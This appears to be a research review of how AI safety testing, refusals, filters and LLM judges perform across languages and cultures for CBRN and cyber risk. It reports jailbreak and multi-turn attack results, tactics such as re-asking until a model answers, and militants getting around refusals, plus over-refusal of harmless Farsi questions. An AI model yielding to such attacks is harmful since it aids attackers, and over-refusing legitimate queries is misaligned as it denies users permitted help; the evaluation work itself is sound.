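A hacking agent that autonomously attacks English-language software meets most of these conditions. A model that has gone through English-only unlearning doesn't, and neither does a trial of how much a chatbot helps beginners. Models are likely to score highest in English on questions about laboratory work, but even a few exceptions would matter.

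An experiment could check this directly. Specialists would write one set of questions from English technical sources and another from, say, Chinese sources that have no English edition. Other specialists would translate each set into the other language. The researchers would then put every question to a version of the model without refusals, in both languages and with the same tools and number of attempts. They could begin with a harmless but demanding subject, such as repairing industrial machinery.

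If the English ceiling holds, the model should do at least as well in English on both sets. If it does better in Chinese on the questions from Chinese sources, English testing misses some of its ability. The researchers should also count the questions that the model solves only in Chinese. It would solve a few more questions by luck with extra attempts in any language, so they should compare three attempts in each language with six in English.

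The experiment would need about 460 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between the two languages, assuming they gave different results on 15% of the questions. Repeating the test after English-only unlearning would show whether the removed knowledge was still available in Chinese. Measuring uplift would require a separate trial with people who read only Chinese, half using the model and half using a Chinese search engine.

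## Do refusals and filters hold in other languages?

Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages than in English, but the gap depends on the model and the test, and some models do worst in English. The main public studies cover harms such as theft, violence and breaches of privacy, so they give only indirect evidence about how models respond to CBRN and cyber requests. They also provide little evidence about the filters that developers build around their most capable models.

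### Two models in ten languages

The ten-language exercise mentioned earlier is the main government test of safeguards across languages. Singapore led it, with institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The report first came out in June 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two tested models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight, but reports their results only under the labels Model A and Model B.

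The English set has 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. An LLM judge and human graders decided whether each answer was acceptable. The human verdict was used where they disagreed.

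On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. Most languages, including high-resource ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English, and those for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. The usual pattern reversed for privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B.

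The institutes also analysed their own languages in more detail. The table shows their main safeguard findings and the share of answers on which the LLM judge and the human graders disagreed.

| Language | Safeguard findings | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaks worked in 64% and 33% of cases on the two models, compared with 26% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many unreadable or irrelevant answers | 15.0% |
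| Mandarin | 65% and 67% of answers to jailbreaks acceptable | 10.6% |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, only the Farsi answer was unacceptable | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Swahili | Up to 31 points between the two models in one category | 5% or less |
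| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English | 5% or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker than English | 5% or less |
| English | Privacy weaker than in other languages | 5% or less |

Not all rows use the same prompts. The Canadian team tested 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, and neither set included the jailbreaks, where the models did worst. A direct comparison with Japanese or Korean would therefore make the models look too good in Cantonese and Farsi. Most results also come from a single run.

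The jailbreak prompts come from Meta's CyberSecEval. Many are designed to make a model break an earlier instruction, for example by revealing a made-up password. The Japanese result shows that one model was much easier to get to break its instructions in Japanese, but it doesn't show that the model would have given dangerous help. The institutes also put the instruction and the attack in the same message, which made it harder for a model to identify which to follow.

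None of the five categories covers CBRN. The institutes took four of them largely or entirely from AILuminate but did not use its CBRNE category.

### What the LLM judge missed

A judge can distort a result more than the share of disagreements suggests. Japan's team published a full comparison for 400 AILuminate prompts in Japanese.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the human graders | 81 | 30 |
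| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |

The judge raised no false alarms, but it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers, or 53%. It rated 10% of Model 1's answers unacceptable, while humans rated 20% unacceptable. The judge still ranked the two models in the right order. But if a judge catches nearly all failures in English and only half in Japanese, a model that fails twice as often in Japanese will appear about equally safe in both languages.

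Most disagreements in the exercise arose when a model gave a warning and then provided harmful information anyway. The judge often treated the warning as enough. This mistake is worrying for CBRN testing because a disclaimer doesn't make a useful answer any less helpful to an attacker.

The judge was also bad at recognising refusals. The Japanese graders counted 376 refusals among the 800 answers (47%), while the judge counted 217 (27%). One reason may be politeness, as Vij and colleagues report that the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the beginning of the answer.

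The human verdicts also had flaws. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds, and several languages had only one grader. According to the Japanese team, the graders could see the judge's verdict. If that swayed them, the real disagreement between graders and judge is larger than reported.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A model may give an unsafe answer in Bengali because it is unsafe in every language, because the question is hard to handle, because it has general trouble with Bengali, or because the translation changed the question. The failure rate in Bengali counts all of these cases together.

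Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with a method from educational testing. They put MultiJail's questions, in all ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model with up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten answers per question from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

Their statistical model separates four main quantities:

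- **Robustness (θ):** how reliably a model responds safely in general.
- **Hardness (β):** how difficult a question is to handle safely, even in English.
- **Language difficulty (γ):** how much harder a language makes all questions for all models.
- **Cross-lingual gap (τ):** how much harder one particular question is in one particular language, beyond what the other three explain.

In a school exam, these would correspond to the student's ability, the difficulty of a question, the effect of sitting the exam in a foreign language, and a question that went wrong in translation. The formula combines them like this:

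P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Two more terms improve the fit. The term δ accounts for a model being safer or less safe in a given language, and α describes how sharply a question separates safe models from unsafe ones.

In an invented example where α is 1 and δ is 0, a model with a robustness of 2 answers a question of hardness 0 safely in 88% of cases in English. This falls to 82% in a language with a difficulty of 0.5, and to 50% if the question also has a gap of 1.5 in that language. In the real data, the median size of the gap was 0.46 and the largest was 8.56.

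To check the method, the researchers hid all the results for one language and predicted them from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.875, compared with 0.70 for predictions based only on each model's average safety. This supports the general approach but not the estimates of τ, which can't improve predictions for a language with no results.

#### Models that are least safe in English

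The earlier finding that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English looks different when broken down by developer.

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The result comes mostly from Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the questions in English, about 15% in Swahili and Javanese, and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Most of the 22 configurations also differ only in how random the answers are, so they are not independent cases. When the researchers used one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English.

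They repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of questions, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. They treat this as confirmation that the pattern is not limited to Grok. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones among the 22, so whether a model is least safe in English depends partly on the questions.

Nobody has explained the reversal. Misunderstanding accounts for little of it, and poor translation would normally make the other languages look worse. The developers may have balanced helpfulness and caution differently. Most of the 16 models are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the models with the most dangerous abilities.

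#### Gaps in questions about weapons

The largest cross-lingual gaps were more common in questions about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than abstract harms, such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average was 4.02 for theft, 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination. This suggests that a model can be reasonably safe in a language overall but less safe on questions about weapons, which matters for CBRN.

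There is little evidence for such a weak spot. One badly translated question about stealing a car accounts for 7 of the 15 largest gaps and much of the high figure for theft. In Bengali, "hot-wire" had become "warm up". An answer to the changed question might be harmless, so the gap may reflect the translation more than the model. The figure for weapons doesn't depend on that question, but the category mixes ordinary weapons with poisons and the like. Only one of the 15 largest gaps is for a question about a biological agent.

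Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, which suggests that tests on general harms are some guide to how a model responds to questions about weapons. This pattern was strong in MultiJail but barely met the researchers' standard in XSafety. It was also found in short, blunt questions, and a developer could change it by giving a model extra training on CBRN.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a question on one attempt and answering it on the next. This helps anyone who can keep asking. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks three times has a 27% chance of getting an answer. Testing each question only once, as in most of the ten-language exercise, can't reveal this inconsistency.

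### Conversations and agents

Most of these tests consist of a single question, but a determined person can continue after a refusal. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents go along with harmful tasks over a whole conversation. It used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, each worded in four ways. Another language model played the user and pursued the task for up to ten turns, with up to ten different plans. The score measures how fully the agent carried out the task.

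In English, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1% when given the whole request at once and 72.7% in conversation. The researchers then tested Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Neither attack success nor harmful task completion rose consistently in the lower-resource languages.

That doesn't prove that the refusals held. An agent has to operate its tools correctly to score well, so weaker refusals could raise its score while weaker skills lowered it, as in the earlier invented example of languages A and B. The simulated user was also a language model and may have been less persuasive in Telugu than in English. Talokar and colleagues had all the plans written in English, whatever the language of the conversation. A fluent human attacker might have had more success.

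Marx and Dunaiski, however, found that language significantly affected harmful output over several turns of conversation but not in single requests, according to *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models treat requests that would shift power. If so, single-question tests can miss a language gap.

Nawal and colleagues tested models that could fetch a harmful web page. When the models fetched nothing, only 2.0% of their responses were harmful. In two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, more than 96% of the responses without a fetch were refusals. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up only 65.5% of these responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole, and many of the others showed that the model couldn't understand or answer.

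Size alone doesn't make a model safe. Gemma-4-31B, the larger of those two models, answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests without fetching anything, depending on the language, while Qwen-3.5-27B answered none that way.

### Why the studies disagree

The age of the models explains some of the conflict. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. Llama 2, which showed the large gap described earlier, is also an early model. Many of the newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave unsafe answers to fewer than 7% of questions across all languages, which limits how large a gap can be. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested are also newer, but they still fetched harmful pages far more often in lower-resource languages than in English.

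The studies also treat garbled answers differently. In the ten-language exercise, an acceptable answer was supposed to be relevant as well as safe, but the Telugu and French teams found that some answers passed only because the model had misunderstood or written something unreadable. Zhang and colleagues removed incoherent answers from the count. In the agent study, a muddled attempt earned a lower score, so a language failure can look like an incomplete attack.

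A weak model may appear safe in Telugu only because it writes nonsense. After its next update it may write a competent answer, and it would no longer appear safe even though its safeguards had not changed. Apertus carries a similar risk because its refusals are weaker in Serbian.

Translation errors are common enough to affect individual results. Native speakers checked 945 of the translated MultiJail questions in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. Such errors can produce the extreme cases that attract attention, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the cross-lingual gaps, so it can't account for the overall pattern.

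Changing the judge can also affect a result as much as changing the language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the share of GPT-4o mini's answers rated unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. They found that GPT-5.2 agreed with two human graders on 93% and 97% of 300 answers, much better than the judge in the Japanese part of the joint exercise. But both graders were co-authors and relied on Google Translate for many of the languages, so they may have made some of the same errors as the judge.

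Researchers are also covering more languages, with 79 in a study from October 2026. Testing more languages will show how common the gaps are, but it won't settle the conflict unless researchers also agree on how to count answers that are neither refusals nor usable help.

### Filters in the deployed product

A filter can stop a harmful answer that the model generates, so a low refusal rate in one language doesn't necessarily mean that the product is unsafe in that language. A product can also be less safe in one language than in another even if the model's refusal rates are the same. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests in both English and Thai, and its filter stops 99% of those answers in English but 90% in Thai. One request in a thousand then succeeds in English, compared with ten in a thousand in Thai.

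The existing studies mostly can't separate a model's refusals from the effect of its filters. Open-weight models such as those in the ten-language exercise can run without a developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues reached their models through commercial services, which may block requests before or after the model processes them. They counted the blocked requests for Grok in four languages, with 50,400 requests in each language.

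| Language | Blocked requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 410 | 0.8% |
| English | 304 | 0.6% |
| Javanese | 245 | 0.5% |
| Swahili | 114 | 0.2% |

The service blocked more than three times as many requests in Bengali as in Swahili, so something other than the amount of text available in each language must matter. These blocks were too rare to affect the overall results much. The questions covered general harms, and the reasons for the blocks are unknown, so the figures can't be used to judge how well a specialised filter for biology or hacking would work.

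Results from LLM judges are another piece of indirect evidence about filters, because both classify texts as harmful or not. A filter that accepted warnings as readily as the judge in the joint exercise did would let through many harmful answers in Japanese. However, developers can train a filter for one narrow subject, which should make it more reliable than a general model given instructions.

The language of the answer matters too. In the joint exercise, one model gave English answers to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and in another part of the exercise, 62% of the Japanese AILuminate prompts received English answers. A filter that works best in English would handle such answers more easily, even if it had trouble with the original request. This would help less as models became better at answering in the user's language.

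Developers publish some information about safeguards in other languages, but much of it is too general to show how well the filters work. In the survey described earlier, few system cards covered safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. The French AILuminate grade for Mistral Large doesn't show how much filtering contributes, because it covers the model with an output filter and MLCommons lists no French grade for the model alone.

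The Frontier Model Forum expressed uncertainty about whether the model or the filters fail outside English, which suggests that no public results answer the question. Its members operate some of the most important CBRN and cyber filters, so it would probably have cited any such results. The members may still have unpublished results.

SecureBio's comparison of an OpenAI model with and without its filters, described earlier, would be worth repeating in several languages. It would show whether a filter makes up for the model's weak refusals or has the same weakness.

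Such a test would also need harmless questions about biology and computer security. *PowerBench* cites earlier work showing that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. In the joint exercise, Model A often refused harmless Farsi questions about intellectual property. A filter that blocked every Farsi question about viruses would score perfectly on a test containing only harmful Farsi questions about them, but it would also block an Iranian doctor's legitimate questions.

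## What does local context change besides the language?

A translated question about laboratory supplies may still assume American suppliers, regulators and websites. Local context could affect both how a model responds and how much harm the same response does. Researchers have measured how models handle local context in everyday matters and ordinary crime. For CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks, the case for multicultural testing rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that "more work remains to be done".

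### What a multicultural test would vary

The same answer can have different consequences in different countries. To take a harmless example, suppose a model correctly names the antibiotic for an infection. The patient can buy it within the hour if pharmacies there sell antibiotics without a prescription, but otherwise still has to see a doctor.

The Forum applies this reasoning to biology, arguing that an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker meaningful help in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The table lists the factors a multicultural test could vary and how well the evidence supports each one.

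| What the test varies | Why it could matter | Evidence for CBRN or cyber harms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on access to materials | Instructions are more useful to someone who can get the materials | Argued by the Forum, without measurements |
| Institutions | Authorities differ in how likely they are to notice and stop a plot | Argued by the Forum, without measurements |
| Infrastructure | Laboratories, software and defences differ between countries | Argued by the Forum, without measurements |
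| Likely attackers | Groups differ in skills, money, contacts and languages | Interviews about one group's use of AI, without measured effects |
| What people can already find | Uplift is smaller where people can do well without the model | Follows from the definition of uplift, but the size of local differences is unknown |

The claims about rules, institutions and infrastructure are plausible, but they concern what happens after the model answers. A tester who sent the same request from two countries could get identical answers and miss the effect. To measure it, experts would have to grade each answer against the conditions in each country.

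Local rules probably matter most for individuals with little money. A well-funded group may be able to buy abroad or send someone to a country with weaker controls, and the underlying science is the same everywhere.

Cyberattacks often involve two countries. The attacker's local context determines what they can find and whom they can ask, and the target's determines which software, documents and defenders they encounter. A test translated entirely into Portuguese and set in Brazil would not cover a Brazilian attacker targeting a company in Japan.

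Uplift trials already contain local assumptions, even if nobody varies them. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had experts grade how well each plan dealt with obtaining resources and estimate how likely security forces were to stop the plot at each stage. Both judgments could change if the experts assessed the same plan for another country. The eligibility rules also refer to AP classes, which are college-level courses in American high schools, so a trial in India or Kenya would need its own definition of a person with minimal training.

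### Separating language from culture

To find out whether culture matters apart from language, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with questions about everyday life. One template asks at what age children start preschool in the United States or China, with each country's question written in both English and Chinese.

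The full set has 9,500 short-answer questions in seven languages, with 500 for each combination of language and country. Every comparison involves English or the United States, so the study can't show how a model answers questions about Iran in Korean. Ying and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even when the questions were in Spanish, seven of the eight models scored higher on questions about American life than on questions about life in Spain. The gap was 15.6 points for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, but only 1 point for Claude. A model can therefore be fluent in a language and still know less about a country where people speak it than about another country, though this seems to be a smaller problem for stronger models.

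The language also made a difference when the country stayed the same. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Iran, they scored about 1 point lower in Persian than in English. The researchers attribute this to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in their training data.

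These results suggest that English questions can miss some of what a model knows. But everyday customs are a favourable case for this idea, because people write about them mostly in the local language, which isn't true of virology. Grading may also explain part of the local languages' advantage. The correct answers came from local people and were translated into English, so an English reply that used a different name for a local snack could have been marked wrong.

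The closest equivalent for CBRN or cyber would be questions about local conditions, such as which permits a laboratory needs or which agency responds to a breach. A model might answer these better in the local language even if it answers chemistry questions best in English.

### Cultural tests stop short of weapons

The Forum's main example of multicultural testing is a red-teaming challenge organized by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. More than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times and identified blind spots about geography, ethnicity and gender.

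The challenge shows that local people can find failures that a translated English test would probably miss, but it provides no evidence about weapons. Someone who grew up in a country can recognise an insulting stereotype without special training, but judging an answer about a pathogen takes expertise in biology. Technical help is also dangerous only if it is accurate enough to use, whereas a stereotype does harm when someone reads it.

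The newer benchmark *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with crime in ten countries, each with one language. For each country, language models with web search proposed local harms and wrote requests about them, and two native speakers selected the best ones. One Korean request, which would not have come from translating an American list of crimes, concerns fraud in *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent.

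Each country has 450 jailbreak prompts. Half of the narrower topics, including phishing, drug trafficking, suicide methods and election disinformation, are the same for every country, and the other half are specific to the country. The shared topics do not include CBRN weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

The table shows how often the jailbreaks worked on five of the ten leading models, according to an LLM judge. Answers that gave only partial or indirect guidance counted as successful jailbreaks.

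| Model | United States | Türkiye | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Average of all ten | 34.5% | 39.1% | 52.8% | 57.0% |

Grok's safeguards were about as strong as Claude's on American prompts but far weaker on Turkish and Korean ones. A developer that tested only the American set would have missed this. The cause could be the language, the local subject or the individual prompts, because each country was tested in only one language and with its own prompts. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

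The comparison between developers may favor Claude and Grok. The team developed the jailbreaks against two OpenAI models and one Google model and kept the attacks that worked on them. Newer models from those two companies may share some of the same weaknesses.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether models notice a cultural problem that the user doesn't mention. In one Turkish scenario, someone asks for help with a larger task that involves throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. On average, the ten models recognised this kind of problem in 83.2% of cases when it was the subject of a short, direct question, and in 49.9% when it was a detail in a longer request.

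If this carried over to dangerous requests, a model might know that a country barely regulates a material and still ignore that fact when deciding how to answer. Choi and colleagues didn't test for this. One of their cultural categories includes laws on controlled substances, but the scenarios involve well-meaning people who might break a rule by accident.

They also found that English prompts improved recognition for the non-European languages and reduced it for the European ones. This differs from what Ying and colleagues found for China and Indonesia. The models are newer and the task is different, since noticing a problem takes more than recalling a fact. Still, testers can't assume that the local language always brings out the most local knowledge.

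### Why uplift depends on the local baseline

A model can provide very different uplift in two places even if it behaves identically in both. Suppose people in two towns try a difficult repair on a water pump. They read the same language and use the same model, but one town has a trade school that publishes good manuals and the other has nothing similar. The model may provide less uplift in the first town because people there can already use the manuals.

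| | Town with the trade school | Town without it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with the model | 12% | 12% |
| Succeed without the model | 10% | 3% |
| Uplift | 2 percentage points | 9 percentage points |

The model multiplies the number of successful repairs by 1.2 in one town and by 4 in the other. Neither a test of the model alone nor a trial that counted only successes with the model would show this difference.

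A police force preparing for attacks needs to know the total number likely to succeed, so for its purposes 12% is equally bad in both places. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know what the release would add, which is why safety frameworks often refer to uplift.

The baseline also affects how easy the uplift is to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 3,800 people per group in the town with the school and about 130 per group in the other town. A trial held where people can already find good information could easily miss a real effect.

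People who do poorly without a model won't always do much better with one. If nobody in a town has the tools for a repair, almost everyone will fail either way. Uplift should be greatest where people have the equipment and materials but lack the knowledge, and a list of countries with little online information isn't enough to identify those places.

### What a trial in Boston can show

The largest public trial of novices in a physical biology laboratory covered only one local setting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience from the greater Boston area. Of these, 81% were undergraduates, and all needed enough English to follow written technical and safety protocols. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

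Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet without language models. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

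The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. In cell culture, one of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

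The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the core tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old, and today's may help more.

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so it did not test whether they could set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. Local rules and infrastructure would matter most at those stages. If the trial had included them, the result could have depended far more on where participants lived.

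The internet group was also a strong baseline. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People who can't follow English videos would probably find fewer demonstrations of lab techniques, so a model might help them more. But models had trouble with some parts of the work even in English, such as choosing DNA fragments and reagents, and could do worse in another language. We can't tell from the Boston result which effect would be larger in Hausa or Vietnamese.

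### What is known about attackers' languages

The best-known chemical attack by a terrorist group happened in Japan. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. Biosecurity specialists interviewed for the article named the cult as the kind of group that AI might help. The attack happened long before chatbots, so it shows only that people with such intentions may work in a language other than English.

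More recent evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the group's use of AI remains conventional, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

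HSToday's detailed account doesn't include the language members used to write to the models. People in northeast Nigeria speak Hausa, Kanuri and other languages, and English is the country's official language. The instructors who taught members to use AI came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Members may therefore also have written in Arabic, though the instructors' origins are weak evidence of this.

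How the group organised its work may matter more than the languages its fighters speak. Both factions had specialist units that ran the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up to commanders or the units, so a few members who wrote good English could have got English-quality answers for everyone. This supports testing in English first, at least for organised groups.

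Members of the group could also ask foreign trainers, experienced fighters and other members for help, so their baseline differs from that of a Boston student with a search engine. Former members said that some models refused sensitive requests, but that trained users found ways around the refusals or asked their trainers for help.

*Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026) notes that the study relies mainly on the interviews, so it reflects what former members remembered and chose to tell. The last interviews took place in mid-2025, before the current models and safeguards. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

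Militants also translate technical material. *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat*, a brief news summary, lists translating technical information among Boko Haram's uses of AI. MEMRI's *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots* (2024) reports that in February 2024 a pro-al-Qaeda media group published a 50-page Arabic book on using chatbots, translated from four English articles. The media group had already translated guides to messaging apps and other software.

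The Arabic book suggests that its publishers expected many readers to prefer Arabic to English. It also shows that material in English can soon become available to people who don't read English, so a baseline measured one year may be too low the next. Developers can find out which languages attackers use more easily than interviewers can, because they can check the conversations on accounts they ban for planning violence. Those conversations would cover only the attackers they catch, and a filter that works best in English would catch a larger share of those who write in English.

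## What would sound multilingual testing require?

A sound test in another language needs items as hard as the English ones and graders who understand both the language and the subject. It also needs hundreds of items, far more than many of the tests described so far have. Developers and governments have promised more multilingual work, but most promises concern models' usefulness to ordinary users, not weapons or cyberattacks.

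### Translating the items

Translation can make a question easier, harder or different, and even an accurate translation can weaken a test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the ten-language exercise, notes that leaving English names in a translated prompt mixes two languages. For Cantonese, the Canadian team first had to choose a dialect and a script. The translation program then kept switching to Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the output. Some prompts no longer tested for misuse once the graders judged them by Canadian law.

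The institutes recommend adapting names, places and cultural references to each language. The Frontier Model Forum argues for native-authored items, because translated ones can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Both approaches make scores harder to compare across languages, since the new questions may differ in difficulty from the English ones. The institutes concede that equivalence is hard to achieve even by rewriting every prompt from scratch.

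CBRN and cyber tests probably need two sets of questions. A translated set can measure the effect of the language, and one written by native speakers can reveal what the English questions miss. For the translated set, testers could ask bilingual specialists to answer half the questions in each language. If the specialists do equally well in both, the translation probably hasn't changed the difficulty.

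Tests of agents are harder to translate because the tools have to match the tasks. For the third joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. They agreed to follow local programming habits, so they translated the descriptions of tools but left keywords unchanged, and translated a tool's name only where local programmers might. They still couldn't test every translated tool, and some failed because a name had changed in the task but not in the tool. One safeguard would be to run a correct solution through each translated environment before testing any model, since a failure at that stage would mean the test is faulty.

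### Finding qualified people

Testing in each language requires evaluators who know the subject well and read the language fluently. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of directly relevant work as signs that an evaluator is qualified. Many virologists who read English or Chinese meet that standard, but far fewer could also grade a detailed answer in Telugu.

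The Forum recommends investing in training such people and sees the government institutes as natural partners for finding them. Training takes years, so in the meantime testers could pair a subject expert with a native speaker who has a security clearance. But the expert would then read the answer in translation, and a good translator may unintentionally fix a confusing step. The native speaker should therefore mark unclear passages instead of clarifying them.

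*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that formal credentials reflect one kind of assessor and that requiring them would exclude useful people. This objection has some merit for languages with few specialists, where an experienced laboratory technician may be a better grader than a professor who rarely uses the language at work.

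### Checking the judge in every language

An LLM judge that works in English can miss half the harmful answers in another language, as the Japanese results showed. The Forum therefore wants testers to validate judges separately for each language and cultural context. The institutes suggest trying different judge models, wordings and instruction languages, and automatically sending borderline answers to a human.

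In the third exercise, the institutes applied several lessons from the second. They used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the graders. France also tried a simpler prompt for the judge. The original had asked the judge to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew.

Validating the judge takes a lot of human grading. Suppose 10% of a model's answers in Korean are unacceptable and testers want to know what share of these the judge misses, to within ten percentage points. They need about 100 unacceptable answers, so people have to grade about 1,000 answers. An abliterated model would supply unacceptable answers much faster, but they might be more blatant than the ones that get past a normal model's safeguards, and so easier for the judge to catch.

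### Secrecy, export law and leaks

Translation exposes sensitive questions to more people and services, so the Forum proposes cleared staff, stricter handling rules and shared infrastructure with controlled access. The Canadian team used Microsoft's translator inside Excel for data security. That may have been enough for questions about privacy and copyright, but a translation model on an offline computer would be safer for CBRN questions. Its drafts might be worse, in which case the cleared native speaker who corrects them would have more work.

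Export controls restrict who can work on the tests. The Forum names two American regimes, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The Forum proposes additional legal oversight and separate handling procedures for each country. Alternatively, each country's institute could write its own questions and share only aggregate results. This would keep technical content within each country, but the institutes couldn't compare their scores directly because their questions would differ.

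Test questions that leak into training data also distort comparisons between languages. If a model has seen the English questions and answers, its English score may rise more than its Korean score, and the leak will look like a language gap. Developers sometimes put a unique marker in test files so they can filter the files out of training data, but a translated copy may lose the marker.

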